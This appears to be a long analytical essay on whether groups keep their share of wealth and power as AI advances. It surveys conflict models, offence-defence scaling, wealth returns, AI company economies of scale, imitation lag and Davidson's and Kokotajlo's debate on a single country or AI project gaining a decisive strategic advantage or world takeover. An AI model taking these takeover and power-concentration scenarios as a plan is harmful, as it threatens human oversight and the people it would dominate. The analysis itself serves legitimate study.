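The contestants' shares can still change when these conditions hold and both survive. The country with 30 units survived and gained on its rival because m was low. For shares to stay roughly constant without an authority to protect them, force must be decisive enough to stop the weak from gaining on the strong, but not so decisive that the strong eliminate the weak. The income condition is also harder for humans to meet than for AI systems if people need more resources to stay alive than a machine needs to keep running.

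Hirshleifer treated each side as a single actor, and in that model the balance breaks down abruptly once m passes a certain value above one. Hausken (2006), in *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, reached a more hopeful result by treating each side as a group of individuals who would each rather let the others do the fighting. In this version, the balance can survive even when m is large, although it becomes easier to upset. AI could undo some of this protection, because an army of AI systems that all worked faithfully for one owner would have little reason to shirk and would behave more like Hirshleifer's single actor.

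The number of contestants also affects whether power stays equal. *The Economics of Power Consolidation* (Papazyan, 2025) models families or other groups that build up power, such as weapons or money for lobbying, and use it in repeated conflicts over resources. Close rivals push one another to accumulate more, which keeps them level, but a group that is far behind or far ahead has less reason to keep trying. Competition can keep power equal in a small society, but Papazyan proved that once a society is large enough, equality becomes unstable and power ends up with a few groups or one.

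In Papazyan's result, power becomes concentrated even if gaining more of it is no easier for groups that are already powerful. Groups with the same options can therefore become unequal, because those that fall behind may stop using those options. The result concerns unchecked competition, so it leaves open whether laws or agreements could prevent the concentration.

### Domination and vetoes

"Offence-dominant" describes technology that makes attacking or destroying easier than defending. People sometimes use the term for two different dangers. A weapon might let the strongest group conquer everyone else, or it might let any small group ruin the world. To conquer, a group must defeat its rivals and keep what they had, but it can hold a veto over everyone's future just by being able to destroy things.

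Conquest is most likely when m is high and one group is well ahead. A veto becomes more dangerous as more groups acquire it. If ten groups could each destroy civilisation, and each had a 0.01% chance of doing so in any year, civilisation would have about a 90% chance of lasting a century. With a thousand such groups, that chance would fall to about 1 in 22,000.

Giving many groups powerful AI makes it harder for one to conquer the rest, but it could also increase the number that can cause a catastrophe. Restricting dangerous technology to a few governments leaves fewer groups able to block others by threatening catastrophe, but it also makes those governments stronger relative to everyone else.

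Making attack easier does not always make states worse off. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because a small army is then enough to deter an attack. They do worst when offence has a moderate advantage, because they must arm heavily and the wars that still break out are large. When offence has a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be quicker and less damaging. This last result gives little reassurance about a weapon that could destroy everything at once.

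### How the balance changes with investment

AI may multiply the effort that goes into both attack and defence. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) studies what happens when both sides invest more. In its models of ground invasions and software flaws, extra investment helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

In one version of the invasion model, a border has ten points, an attacker needs more than twice the defender's force to break through at a point, and neither side can usefully place more than 1 unit of force at any point. If each side has 2 units in total, the defender places 0.2 at each point. The attacker puts 1 unit at each of two points and loses 0.4 at each, so 1.2 units get through. If each side has 5 units, the defender places 0.5 at each point, and nothing gets through because the attacker would need more than 1 unit at a point.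 The attacker can therefore break through only if the defender has too little force to protect every point.

Software works similarly. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers know about but the software's developers and users do not. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, both sides search for them independently, and the defender fixes each one it finds. If the attacker finds A flaws and the defender finds D, the attacker can expect to have

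A × (100 − D) / 100

flaws left to use. The table compares an attacker that searches as hard as the defender with one that makes a ninth of the effort, and so 10% of the total.

| Flaws the defender finds | Left for an equal attacker | Left for an attacker with a ninth of the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8.2 | 0.9 |
| 45 | 24.8 | 2.8 |
| 90 | 9.0 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

The smaller attacker always has a ninth as many usable flaws as the larger one. If each flaw lets an attacker steal a similar amount, its gains are proportional to its effort, as the strategy-stealing assumption would suggest. But if one flaw is enough to shut down a power grid, a small attacker could do almost as much damage as a large one.

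The model leaves out the new flaws that programmers keep adding and the delay before a fix takes effect. Finding a flaw protects nobody until the owners of the affected computers install the fix, and attackers can learn where to look from the announcement of the fix. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect automated searches to favour defenders in the long run if they can find most flaws faster than new ones appear. They also note that different AI tools may find the same flaws more often than different human experts do, which would help defenders because an attacker gains nothing from a flaw that the defender has already fixed.

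Missile defence may never reach the point at which more investment by both sides favours the defender. Suppose a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 50% chance of stopping it. On average, a quarter of the missiles get through. If the attacker fires 100 missiles instead of 10, and the defender also fires ten times as many interceptors, the expected number of hits rises from 2.5 to 25. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could surround itself with a wall of interceptors, since they would get in one another's way. Defensive drones might manage it, because they can hover, coordinate and each stop several attackers.

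Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens to future work. A contagious disease could spread from one unprotected place to many others, so a single gap in protection may matter much more than a gap in a border's defenses. Defenders would have to protect nearly everyone, or detect and contain outbreaks faster than they spread. More spending could eventually achieve that, but Garfinkel and Dafoe's results for software don't show that it would.

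The historical record is hard to interpret. Estimates of deaths in conflict show no clear long-run trend despite enormous changes in weapons, which some people find reassuring. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* accepts that this hints at some kind of stability, but argues that deaths do not measure the balance between attack and defence. A country that surrenders because it can't defend itself may suffer few deaths, while two well-defended countries may fight a long and bloody war. The record also can't include a weapon that killed everyone, because nobody would have survived to record it.

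### Deterrence, refusal and policing

Most threats never lead to war because, as Skaperdas explains, war destroys resources, has an uncertain outcome, and can leave the winner with land but too few people to work it. Suppose two sides are contesting 100 units, war would destroy 30 of them, and one side has a 60% chance of winning. That side could expect 42 units from war and its rival 28, so both would prefer a settlement that gives them 60 and 40.

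Such a settlement prevents destruction but may not preserve each side's share. If the side with the 60% chance previously owned 20 units, it has tripled its holdings to 60 without fighting. Deterrence also requires a rival with something to lose, so it works better against a government that wants to keep its country than against an AI that expects to be deleted.

The majority could instead adopt a policy of never yielding to threats. A group that wants resources would then gain nothing by threatening, and would lose its own share by carrying out the threat. But in the example with 100 units, a group able to commit to its threat would still find it worth making if it thought the majority had more than a 2% chance of backing down. The policy therefore has to be almost perfectly believable, and even then it would not deter anyone content to see the world destroyed.

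Policing can work whatever the attacker's motives. A majority with 99% of the world's force can usually stop a group with 1% if it finds the group in time. But policing has to succeed almost every time. If police stop 99% of attempts to cause a global catastrophe, the chance that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds is about 63%. They would have to stop 99.99% to reduce that chance to 1%. Surveillance thorough enough to do this would raise Carlsmith's worry about a totalitarian authority again.

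Investing in defence before attackers catch up avoids some of these problems. In the software model, if an attacker and a defender each find 50 flaws, the attacker has 25 left to use. If the defender finds 90 before the attacker has found more than 10, the attacker has only 1 left. Developers can help by giving defenders early access to powerful models. But defenders often need permission to change computers they don't own, and they have to test repairs before installing them. Attackers can ignore the law and the damage they cause, which is a version of Carlsmith's point about moral constraints.

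Better measurements could settle part of the question. For software, researchers could track how often different AI systems find the same flaws, and whether owners install fixes faster than attackers learn to exploit them. If fixes usually come first as AI improves, small groups should find it harder to gain share by hacking. For biology, researchers could compare the resources needed to cause a large outbreak with those needed to contain one, including the time it takes to protect people. The most important figure in biology is how many groups could gain the ability to destroy civilisation, because that ability would remain dangerous even if defence took fewer resources on average.

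## Whether larger owners and firms grow faster than smaller ones

While threats of destruction favour actors with little to lose, peaceful investment may favour those who already have the most, because a large owner can often do things that a small one can't afford. In that case, shares would shift towards the largest owners even if nobody used force.

Suppose one group owns a fifth of all wealth and earns 7% a year, while everyone else earns 5%, and all of them reinvest everything. After 50 years the group's wealth has grown 29.5-fold and everyone else's 11.5-fold, so the group's share is

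0.2 × 29.5 / (0.2 × 29.5 + 0.8 × 11.5) ≈ 39%

It passes half after about 73 years.

The strategy-stealing assumption could still be true in this world, because it compares only groups of similar size. Two groups that each owned a fifth might both earn 7%. Unequal groups keep their shares only if there are also constant returns to scale, meaning that twice the resources bring twice the gain. With increasing returns, they bring more than twice the gain. A simple formula covers both cases:

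gain per year = c × w^a

Here w is an owner's wealth and c is a constant. The growth rate is the gain divided by wealth, or c × w^(a−1). If a is 1, everyone's wealth grows at the same rate. If a is 1.1, the wealth of an owner with ten times as much as another grows about 26% faster, for example at 6.3% a year instead of 5%.

Increasing returns also limit Taylor's copying argument, because a copy of the rival earns the same return only if it is as large as the rival. Suppose the rival owns 20% of wealth and earns 7%, while 80 other owners hold 1% each. Even if they all use the rival's methods, they earn only 5%. If they combine into four pools of 20%, they also earn 7% and no share changes. But if the rival owned 60%, the others could not match its size even by pooling everything they own. Pooling, where it is possible, can therefore overcome increasing returns for a majority but not for a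 minority facing a larger rival.

### Returns on large and small fortunes

*Heterogeneity and Persistence in Returns to Wealth* (Fagereng, Guiso and colleagues, 2020) measured returns using tax records for all taxpayers in Norway from 2004 to 2015. Norway taxes wealth as well as income, so the records cover what people own and owe. People at the 90th percentile of net worth had annual returns 18 percentage points higher than people at the 10th. After tax, the gap was 10 points.

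Much of this gap comes from debt. The poorest fifth owed more than they owned, and the study calculates a person's return by subtracting interest payments from investment income, then dividing by the value of their assets without subtracting their debts. Someone with $10,000 in the bank earning 1%, and $40,000 of debt costing 5%, has a return of −19%. That person is losing money, but this doesn't show that a million dollars grows faster than a hundred thousand.

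Financial wealth, such as bank deposits and shares, allows a fairer comparison. When Fagereng and colleagues ranked people by financial wealth, the average return after inflation rose from −0.44% at the 10th percentile to 1.15% at the 90th. If that 1.6-point gap lasted 50 years and nobody added or withdrew money, the ratio of the larger fortune to the smaller one would grow to 2.2 times its starting value.

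Part of the gap reflects risk, since wealthier people own more shares. In some stock market crash years, such as 2008, wealthier people earned lower returns over part of the wealth range. But banks also pay higher interest on larger deposits, and returns still rose with wealth after the researchers adjusted for how much each person's returns fluctuated. They attribute some of the remaining differences to financial knowledge and talent for running businesses.

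Bach, Calvet and Sodini (2020), in *Rich Pickings*, reached a different conclusion using records of every Swedish household between 2000 and 2007. Returns over a few years depend heavily on luck, so they used models of asset prices to estimate each household's expected return on net wealth. Expected returns barely varied with wealth between the 30th and 90th percentiles, where they exceeded the risk-free rate by 4.5 to 5 percentage points. The excess was 0.4 points for households in the second-poorest tenth and 8.3 points for the richest 0.01%.

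Bach and colleagues found that most of the gap was payment for systematic risk, the risk of events such as stock market crashes that affect many investments at once. They found no evidence that the rich were better at choosing investments. They attribute their disagreement with the Norwegian study partly to differences in how the two teams valued private companies. Norwegian households also own fewer shares and investment funds than Swedish households, worth about 8% of GDP compared with 34%, so risk-taking should explain less of their returns.

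If large owners grow faster because they take more risk, a small owner can copy them by buying riskier assets. That is harder for someone who might need their savings to pay rent during a crash. Small owners who choose safer assets will still tend to lose share, even though they could have kept it.

Risk also affects individual rich families differently from the rich as a group. Among the richest 0.01% of households in Sweden, risks specific to each household's own investments, often in private companies, gave yearly returns a standard deviation of 27.5%. Large swings slow compound growth. For example, a fortune that gains 50% and then loses 50% ends up a quarter smaller. The swings reduce yearly growth by roughly half the square of the standard deviation, which is about 3.8 percentage points for these households. For households between the 80th and 90th percentiles of wealth, whose standard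 deviation was 6%, the reduction is about 0.2 points. A typical fortune at the very top may therefore grow little faster than a comfortable family's, while a few lucky families pull up the average. Wealth could then become more concentrated even though no particular family is likely to gain.

### University endowments

The economist Thomas Piketty studied US university endowments because they publish their returns and most private investors don't. From 1980 to 2010, these funds earned an average of 8.2% a year after inflation and management costs. Those below $100 million earned 6.2%, while Harvard, Yale and Princeton earned 10.2%. At those rates, the larger funds would grow about three times as much as the smaller ones over 30 years.

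Researchers also disagree about why large endowments earn higher returns. In *Secrets of the Academy*, Lerner, Schoar and Wang (2008) studied 1,300 educational endowments between 1992 and 2005 and credited the success of elite funds to both economies of scale and skill. Tuo Chen of Columbia University, whose research appears in CIO's *The Yale (and Harvard, Stanford, MIT…) Model*, attributed the higher returns of large funds from 2000 to 2013 to risk.

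The advantage also seems to vary over time. CEPR's *Harvard's Choice* describes a study in which all eight Ivy League endowments earned less over ten years than a simple mix of 60% stock index funds and 40% bonds. Harvard trailed by more than 3 percentage points a year. In NACUBO-Commonfund's survey of 657 institutions, returns for the best and worst size groups differed by only 1.3 points in the 2025 financial year. Cambridge Associates' *Fiscal Year 2025 College and University Investment Pool Returns* reports almost identical median returns for endowments under $200 million and those over $3 billion. But ordinary shares did well that year, and they make up 60% of the smallest endowments in the NACUBO-Commonfund survey and 25% of the largest, so these results don't show that the long-run gap has gone.

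### What small owners gain by pooling

A research team that costs $1 million a year would use up 10% of a $10 million endowment annually. If a thousand such endowments formed one fund, the same team would cost each of them 0.01% of its assets a year. Pooled funds can therefore give small owners many of the advantages of size.

Many small owners don't invest well. In *The Risk, Reward, and Asset Allocation of Nonprofit Endowment Funds*, Lo, Matveyev and Zeume (2025) examined about 40,000 US endowments between 2008 and 2020, most of them outside universities. The average fund earned 4.3% a year after costs, while a cautious mix of standard investments would have earned 6.7%. Small funds did worse than large ones, even after adjusting for risk. Small funds kept over a third of their money in cash and bonds, compared with 4% for the largest funds. They also more often bought individual securities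 instead of diversified funds, which was associated with returns about 1 percentage point a year lower.

A small fund can change these habits without growing, and it can also hire outside advisers. Funds that managed their own investments earned 0.4 percentage points a year less than those with outside advisers, although funds that paid higher fees tended to earn less after costs. In the NACUBO-Commonfund survey, more than half of the universities with endowments below $500 million outsourced their investment management, while none with over $5 billion did. Good AI advice might close more of the gap between small and large funds at very low cost.

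Small investors who pool their money still can't copy every advantage of large ones. Klose (2019), a student thesis on the two largest university endowments, found that smaller endowments tended to copy the strategies of larger ones after a delay, and that the average fund did not benefit much. Klose attributes this to poor timing and a lack of the contacts and special access that large investors have. The managers of a successful private fund may accept only a limited amount of money and take it from investors they already know.

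Pooling also separates income from control. Someone who invests in an index fund receives the returns, but the fund's manager usually casts the votes at company meetings. Millions of small investors could therefore keep their share of the world's wealth while a few managers gained influence over companies. To keep their influence too, the investors would need a way to tell the managers how to vote.

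### How small accidents decide a market

Companies can also benefit from size through network effects, which make a product, such as a messaging app, more useful as more people use it. In 1989, the economist Brian Arthur published a model of how chance can determine which technology wins when such effects are present.

Suppose two technologies, A and B, compete for customers who arrive one at a time, in random order, and each make a permanent choice. Half the customers start out valuing A at 10 and B at 7, and the other half value A at 7 and B at 10. Each customer also adds 1 to the value of the chosen technology for everyone who arrives later.

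At first, everyone buys their favourite. If A's fans happen to arrive more often, A builds up a lead. A fan of B gets 7 from A itself, 3 less than from B, but once A leads by four customers, its larger network is worth more than that difference. From then on, both kinds of customer choose A and its lead only grows, which Arthur called lock-in.

With these numbers, lock-in takes 16 customers on average, and each technology starts with an even chance of winning. If the first two customers prefer A, A's chance of winning rises to 75%. Without network effects, everyone would keep buying their favourite, and each technology's market share would approach 50%.

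The worse technology can win. Suppose all customers value technology A at 10, plus 0.1 for each earlier customer who chose it, and technology B at 4, plus 0.3 for each earlier customer who chose it. The first customer chooses A, and so does everyone after. After a hundred customers, A is worth 20, but B would have been worth 34 if they had chosen it.

Before the first customer arrives, the owners of A and B each expect half the market. After the market locks in to A, the owner of B can copy everything the owner of A does and still get no new customers. In this kind of market, copying a rival's strategy preserves a company's expected share at the start, but not the share it holds later.

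### Competition among AI companies

AI companies have large economies of scale because developing a model costs about the same however many people use it. A model that costs $1 billion to develop costs $10 per customer if it has 100 million customers and $100 if it has 10 million. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on computing power in 2024, of which about $5 billion went to research and training rather than serving customers. A smaller company doing the same research would have to recover the same cost from fewer sales.

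Companies also own a growing share of computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that companies owned about 40% of the computing power in its dataset in 2019 and 80% in 2025. Governments and universities, which owned most of the rest, have struggled to keep up.

But the market for AI models did not lock in around the early leader. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that OpenAI's share of business spending on language models fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40%. Network effects are fairly weak when a customer's software can send the same request to a different company's model. They could become stronger if AI agents build up years of hard-to-transfer knowledge about each customer, or if most other software works with only one company's agents.

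Competition has also passed many of the gains to customers. Stanford's 2025 AI Index reported that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, fell from $20 per million tokens (short pieces of text) in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit what companies can charge for similar systems. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best of these models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. A company can therefore charge high prices mainly for abilities that cheaper models don't yet have.

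These figures make it look less likely that one company will dominate permanently, but they are also consistent with a few companies staying far ahead of everyone else. Only a handful can afford the largest training runs, and that group could gain influence even if the ranking within it keeps changing.

### From market share to influence

A company's market share can be very different from its owners' share of all influence. Suppose a company has half the market for AI, the AI market is 2% of the world economy, and the company keeps a fifth of its revenue as profit. Its owners then receive

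0.5 × 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.2% of world income

If AI grew to half the world economy and the profit margin rose to 50%, the same market share would bring them 12.5%. If competition removed all profit, they would earn nothing, however many people used their product.

Someone who owns an equal fraction of every AI company loses nothing when one of them takes customers from another, so lock-in is a risk only for people who have invested mainly in particular companies. Owning part of every company is harder while a leading one is privately held, because small investors usually can't buy its shares.

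Control of a company can be more concentrated than its profits. A founder who owns 10% of a company may hold stock with enough extra votes to decide how it uses all its computers. The founder's income would then understate their influence, so an accurate measure of their share of influence would have to count control of those computers separately.

### Organisations without internal conflict

Companies don't usually grow without limit, even where size helps them. Coordination gets harder as they hire more people, because employees have their own aims. Employees may hide mistakes or compete for promotion, and employers have to pay for supervision. The number of pairs of people who might come into conflict rises from 45 in a staff of ten to 4,950 in a staff of a hundred.

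Wei Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly any intellectual work, could remove this limit. If all of a company's workers were AI systems aligned with its chief executive, their aims would not conflict. The company would then avoid almost all the costs of such conflicts and keep the benefits of size.

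One benefit Wei Dai lists comes from merging monopolies. Suppose customers buy 100 − P units of a product at price P. One monopoly makes an essential part at no cost, and a second uses it to make the product at no further cost. Each adds its own markup, so the first charges 50 for the part and the second charges 75 for the product. They sell 25 units and earn 1,875 between them. A single company that owned both would charge customers 50 instead of 75, sell 50 units and earn 2,500, which is a third more.

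Wei Dai saw no reason, on efficiency grounds alone, why copies of one AI shouldn't control the whole economy. A country might therefore put all its productive resources under one AI, perhaps one aligned with a supreme leader, and outcompete countries that refused to do so.

The argument covers only the costs that come from differing values. A giant AI-run company would still have to find out what its customers want, and copies of one AI might all make the same mistake, where separate companies would have made different ones. Governments could also forbid the mergers. If many owners have equally good AI, all of them can reorganise in the same way, and those who start with more will gain most. Wei Dai's argument is a reason to expect *a* in the earlier formula to rise above 1, and to stay there at sizes where human organisations would have become unwieldy.

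### How people with different values could share an AI

Small owners could respond by combining their resources under one AI, but they would first have to agree on its instructions, whereas a dictator can decide alone. Relatedly, Christiano worried that actors with explicit values may find it easier to coordinate. Two AI systems that can each write down exactly what they want could agree on a weighted mixture of their goals and build a successor to pursue it. People can't write down their values that precisely. *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail* describes the same problem as an advantage for simple goals, which are easier to coordinate around.

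Christiano suggested lotteries, equitable division and voting as remedies. These could work because people who pool flexible influence don't have to agree on its final use. Suppose ten owners with 1 unit each can earn 5% a year separately or 7% together. They tell a shared AI to earn as much as it can and divide the proceeds equally after 30 years. Each owner gets 7.6 units instead of 4.3 and can spend them on anything.

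Some things, such as control of a unique site, are hard to divide. If ten owners hold a lottery with equal chances, each keeps the same expected share, but nine end up without the site. Owners who dislike that risk could agree that the winner will compensate the others. Owners can also vote on questions such as how much risk the AI should take. But six owners who always vote together could decide everything, so the other four would need protection, such as a right to leave with their share of the money.

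These arrangements are less helpful when people disagree about methods. If some of the ten would never allow the AI to lie and the others don't mind, dividing the profits won't resolve the disagreement. They could form separate pools, but each would be smaller and lose some of the benefits of size. Larger and more united coalitions lose less in this way.

### What would settle the question

Researchers could better separate the effects of skill and size on personal wealth from those of risk by following the same Norwegian and Swedish households for several decades and comparing large and small investors who take similar risks. If the gap between them narrows as good AI advice becomes cheap, a lack of knowledge was probably holding small owners back. If it persists among people who hold the same kinds of assets, large owners' access to better investments is a more likely cause, and pooled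 funds would need to obtain that access for their members.

Profits after the cost of developing new models are better evidence than market shares of whether size helps AI companies stay ahead. It probably does if the same companies lead through several generations of models and keep earning high profits, while frequent changes of leader and falling prices would suggest that it doesn't.

Testing Wei Dai's argument requires evidence from organisations that AI systems run with little human help. Economists could compare such organisations at different sizes, using equally capable AI, and estimate *a* directly. If doubling an organisation's resources kept more than doubling its output well beyond the size of today's largest companies, small owners would have to pool their resources to keep their shares. If the gains faded at about the same size as they do now, that would show that human conflict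 is not the main limit on growth today.

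## Whether an early lead in AI widens before others can copy it

An owner can also lose share by copying a rival late. Taylor's theorem assumes that a coalition can copy its opponents without delay, but a real company or country needs time to find out what a rival is doing and copy it. Because of this imitation lag, a group can lose nearly all of its share even if it eventually copies its rival perfectly.

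Suppose a follower repeats everything a leader does, six months later. The follower's output today equals the leader's output six months ago, so the gap between them depends on how much the leader has grown since. If the lag is L and output doubles in time T, then

follower's share of their joint output = 1 / (1 + 2^(L/T))

| Output doubles every | Doublings in six months | Follower's share |
|---|---|---|
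| 25 years | 0.02 | 49.7% |
| 1 year | 0.5 | 41.4% |
| 3 months | 2 | 20% |
| 1 month | 6 | 1.5% |

In every row, the follower will be as rich in six months as the leader is now. The follower's share depends only on L/T, the number of times output doubles during the lag.

A follower with a fixed time lag keeps the same share while growth is steady and loses share only while growth is speeding up. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) compares this to a bicycle race. If two riders are thirty seconds apart on a flat road, the distance between them grows when the leader reaches a downhill stretch, even though the time gap stays the same. If growth slows again, the follower regains its share, just as the distance shrinks when the road flattens. The loss lasts only if growth stays fast, or if the leader uses its temporary advantage to take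 something the follower can't get later.

### How a larger economy could pull away

Davidson applied similar reasoning to whole countries in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. Economies today grow roughly exponentially, and two that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size.

Davidson expects this to change once AI and robots can do nearly all mental and physical work. An economy could then spend its output on making more AI and robot workers, which would produce more output to make still more. Growth would become superexponential, meaning the growth rate would keep rising. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much. But in Epoch AI's simulations, growth becomes explosive near full automation, even when investors are cautious and people can't move to new tasks.

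Davidson's formula for an economy of this kind is

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k Y₀ t)

Here Y₀ is the economy's starting output and k is a constant. The growth rate is k times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. The table shows two economies that start at 2 and 1, with k = 0.01.

| Time t | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
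| 40 | 10 | 1.7 | 86% |
| 49 | 100 | 2.0 | 98% |

The formula gives the larger economy infinite output at t = 50, so it can describe only the period before some limit, such as a shortage of energy or materials, slows growth.

The smaller economy reaches 2, the larger one's starting size, at t = 50. It then follows the same path 50 years late, so this is another case of a fixed lag under accelerating growth. In Davidson's example, a leader is 50% larger than its rival when both are growing at 3% a year, which puts it about 14 years ahead. If output later doubles every two years, those 14 years contain seven doublings, so the leader is then 128 times as large as its rival and has more than 99% of their joint output.

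### Trade and supply chains

The formula treats each country as a closed economy, but countries that trade with one another grow more like a single economy. Suppose the US, which produces about a quarter of world output, stops trading while everyone else continues. With starting sizes of 1 and 3 and the same k, the US share falls from 25% to under 5% by t = 30. A country or trading bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world.

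Davidson thinks a lead in AI might take the US past half of world output. He notes that Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. If US output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, it would go from a third of theirs to eight thirds, or about 73% of the total. By the same calculation, China would reach two thirds of the total.

Britain's share of world output rose from about 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. The rise began long before the steam engine and left Britain far below half. A country that already produces a quarter of world output also has much less room to increase its share. A bloc is a more realistic candidate, because the US and its main allies already produce slightly more than half.

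But no country makes everything it needs. Chip production depends on machines from ASML, a Dutch company, and on TSMC's factories in Taiwan. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third. A leader with 60% of world output would still have 60% and could start to pull away. It might also avoid the lost output by withdrawing from trade gradually, or by threatening to withdraw to get better terms. If output later doubles every year or faster, the leader might accept a brief recession in exchange for lasting dominance.

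This assumes that everyone suffers equally. If the leader's output fell from 60 to 20 while everyone else's fell only from 40 to 20, its advantage would disappear. In a later discussion of the essay, Davidson added that a company like ASML could demand a large part of the gains from working with the leading AI developer. If the leader refused, ASML could wait a few months and work with the runner-up.

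### Why technology tends to spread

Davidson is most uncertain about technological diffusion, the spread of technology from leaders to followers. Copying is usually easier than inventing. In the twentieth century, Japan and China had periods when they grew much faster than the US by adopting existing technology. AI methods spread too. OpenAI's announcement of o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, included a graph showing how performance rose with the computing power used per answer. Davidson thinks that even this announcement made similar systems much easier to build.

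Companies in the leading country would also want to sell abroad. AI can supply mental work, but most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are in other countries. A US company could earn a lot by having its AI show German workers how to build robots in existing German factories. Those robots would then be in Germany and could build more robots there.

Selling technology abroad can make a country richer while reducing its share of wealth. Suppose the leading country has 60 units of wealth and everyone else has 40. One of its companies sells a technology abroad for 10 units, and the buyers are 20 units better off after paying. The leading country now has 70 units out of 130, so its share has fallen from 60% to about 54%. The company would make this sale, but a government that cared only about its country's share would forbid it.

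A government would have to block many profitable sales to outgrow the rest of the world. Davidson can imagine a small group doing this after seizing power in a coup. He thinks it more likely that a US-led bloc would extend its existing controls on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian rivals. He tentatively concludes that the leading AI country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop diffusion.

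A single company would find it easier to refuse such sales, but it would start with far less physical capital. Davidson puts the world's stock of factories, machines and other productive capital at about $400 trillion. Suppose a company alone has the best AI for nine months and starts with $1 trillion of machines that can copy themselves. If the machines double every month, the company ends with $512 trillion. If they double once a year, which was Davidson's estimate for the period just after AGI, it ends with about $1.7 trillion. He considered a company's success unlikely but plausible. He later raised his estimate, because the company might have much better AI than the first AGI by the time the race to build machines began.

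### How a lead could become permanent

A coalition that outgrows everyone else sets a precedent that could later hurt its own members. Davidson imagines a hundred people with equal wealth. If 51 of them trade only with one another, they can outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresee this might prefer that nobody form the first coalition.

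They might go ahead anyway if they like taking risks or can make binding promises not to split again. Davidson finds two other answers more convincing. Members of a bloc may share an ideology, such as support for democracy, that no smaller group could use as a reason to exclude the rest. And if the bloc is a single country, its government can stop it from splitting. This assumes the government stays stronger than the people who own the AI.

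A leader could also secure its position by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so whoever collected the rest would have vastly more energy than everyone else. A leader with 90% of world output would eventually reach the limits of technology, and followers would then catch up unless the leader had already taken 90% of the solar system.

The long-run effect of an early lead depends heavily on the rules for claiming resources. Suppose two countries follow the same path six months apart, each doubling its output every month. If each has half of the solar system reserved for it, the follower fills its half six months after the leader, and their shares return to 50% each. If each keeps whatever it reaches first, and their claims grow in proportion to their output, the leader has 64 of every 65 units when nothing is left to claim.

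Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of the solar system. Other countries might see the danger and try to stop it. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, also pointed out to Davidson that economic size alone doesn't let a country dominate nuclear-armed rivals.

### Whether copying speeds up too

If the lag and the doubling time both fell to a hundredth of their present length, their ratio, L/T, would stay the same and followers would keep their share. The danger is that growth speeds up more than copying does.

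Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that an early lead in AI could become large enough to make world domination possible, even without a sudden jump in AI. He started from Christiano's view that the future will be like the industrial revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He thought that a great power with a 30-year lead in technology could have taken over the world in the industrial era, so a lead of 0.3 to 3 years might be enough at the faster pace. He gave at least a 30% chance that a single AI project would gain the ability to take over the world.

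A project can get ahead without discovering more than the rest of the world combined. Suppose everyone can use 1,000 public ideas, the leading project has 100 private ones, and the runner-up has 50. The leader can then use 1,100 ideas and the runner-up 1,050. If having more ideas speeds up research, the leader will add private ideas faster than the runner-up.

England tried to keep its early industrial technology at home and failed, because spies and entrepreneurs took blueprints and expertise abroad. Kokotajlo thought one AI project would leak much less than a whole economy. The Soviet Union, for example, had spies inside the Manhattan Project but still took four more years to build an atomic bomb.

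In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo later withdrew the argument because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If a field produces 50 ideas a year, a project with 50 private ideas is a year ahead. If the field speeds up to 500 ideas a year, the same 50 ideas put the project only about five weeks ahead.

If all projects keep their ideas private, the leader stays ahead by a constant amount of time. But if 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, its rivals get those ideas too, and its lead in time shrinks quickly as public research accelerates. Kokotajlo still thought a company doing 30% of the important research at the start could probably gain a decisive advantage.

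Kokotajlo later argued, in a discussion of Davidson's essay, that leaks, spying and reverse engineering won't get much faster because people do them at human speed. If the leader's AI makes progress at a hundred times the normal pace, a rival that takes six months to copy a product falls behind by 50 years of normal progress. Leaks might also become much rarer once AI systems do the research, because no employee would know the secrets and no human spy could join the team.

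Davidson replied that followers would have AI too. A copier starts with extra clues, such as a product to take apart, so he saw no reason for AI to speed up invention more than copying. The disagreement then depended on how good the followers' AI would be. Davidson accepted that AI six months behind the leader's might be too weak to keep up during a very rapid burst of software progress. But he expected that burst to end, after which followers would soon have AI about as good as the leader's. If the leader still needed many years to build its factories and robots, the followers could catch up during that time. Kokotajlo expected the leader to own more than half of the world's useful physical capital by the time the burst ended, and thought it would probably find ways to slow its rivals.

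An economic model offers some support for Davidson. Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, assumes that firms replace workers with machines once the machines are cheaper. Poorer countries switch later because their wages are lower and machines cost more to install and run there. If the ratio of machine costs to labour costs is c times as high in the poorer country, and machine costs halve every h years, the lag is

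D = h × log₂ c

A group with a tenfold disadvantage lags by about ten years if costs halve every three years, but by only about ten months if they halve every three months. Faster technological progress would therefore shorten the lag in proportion.

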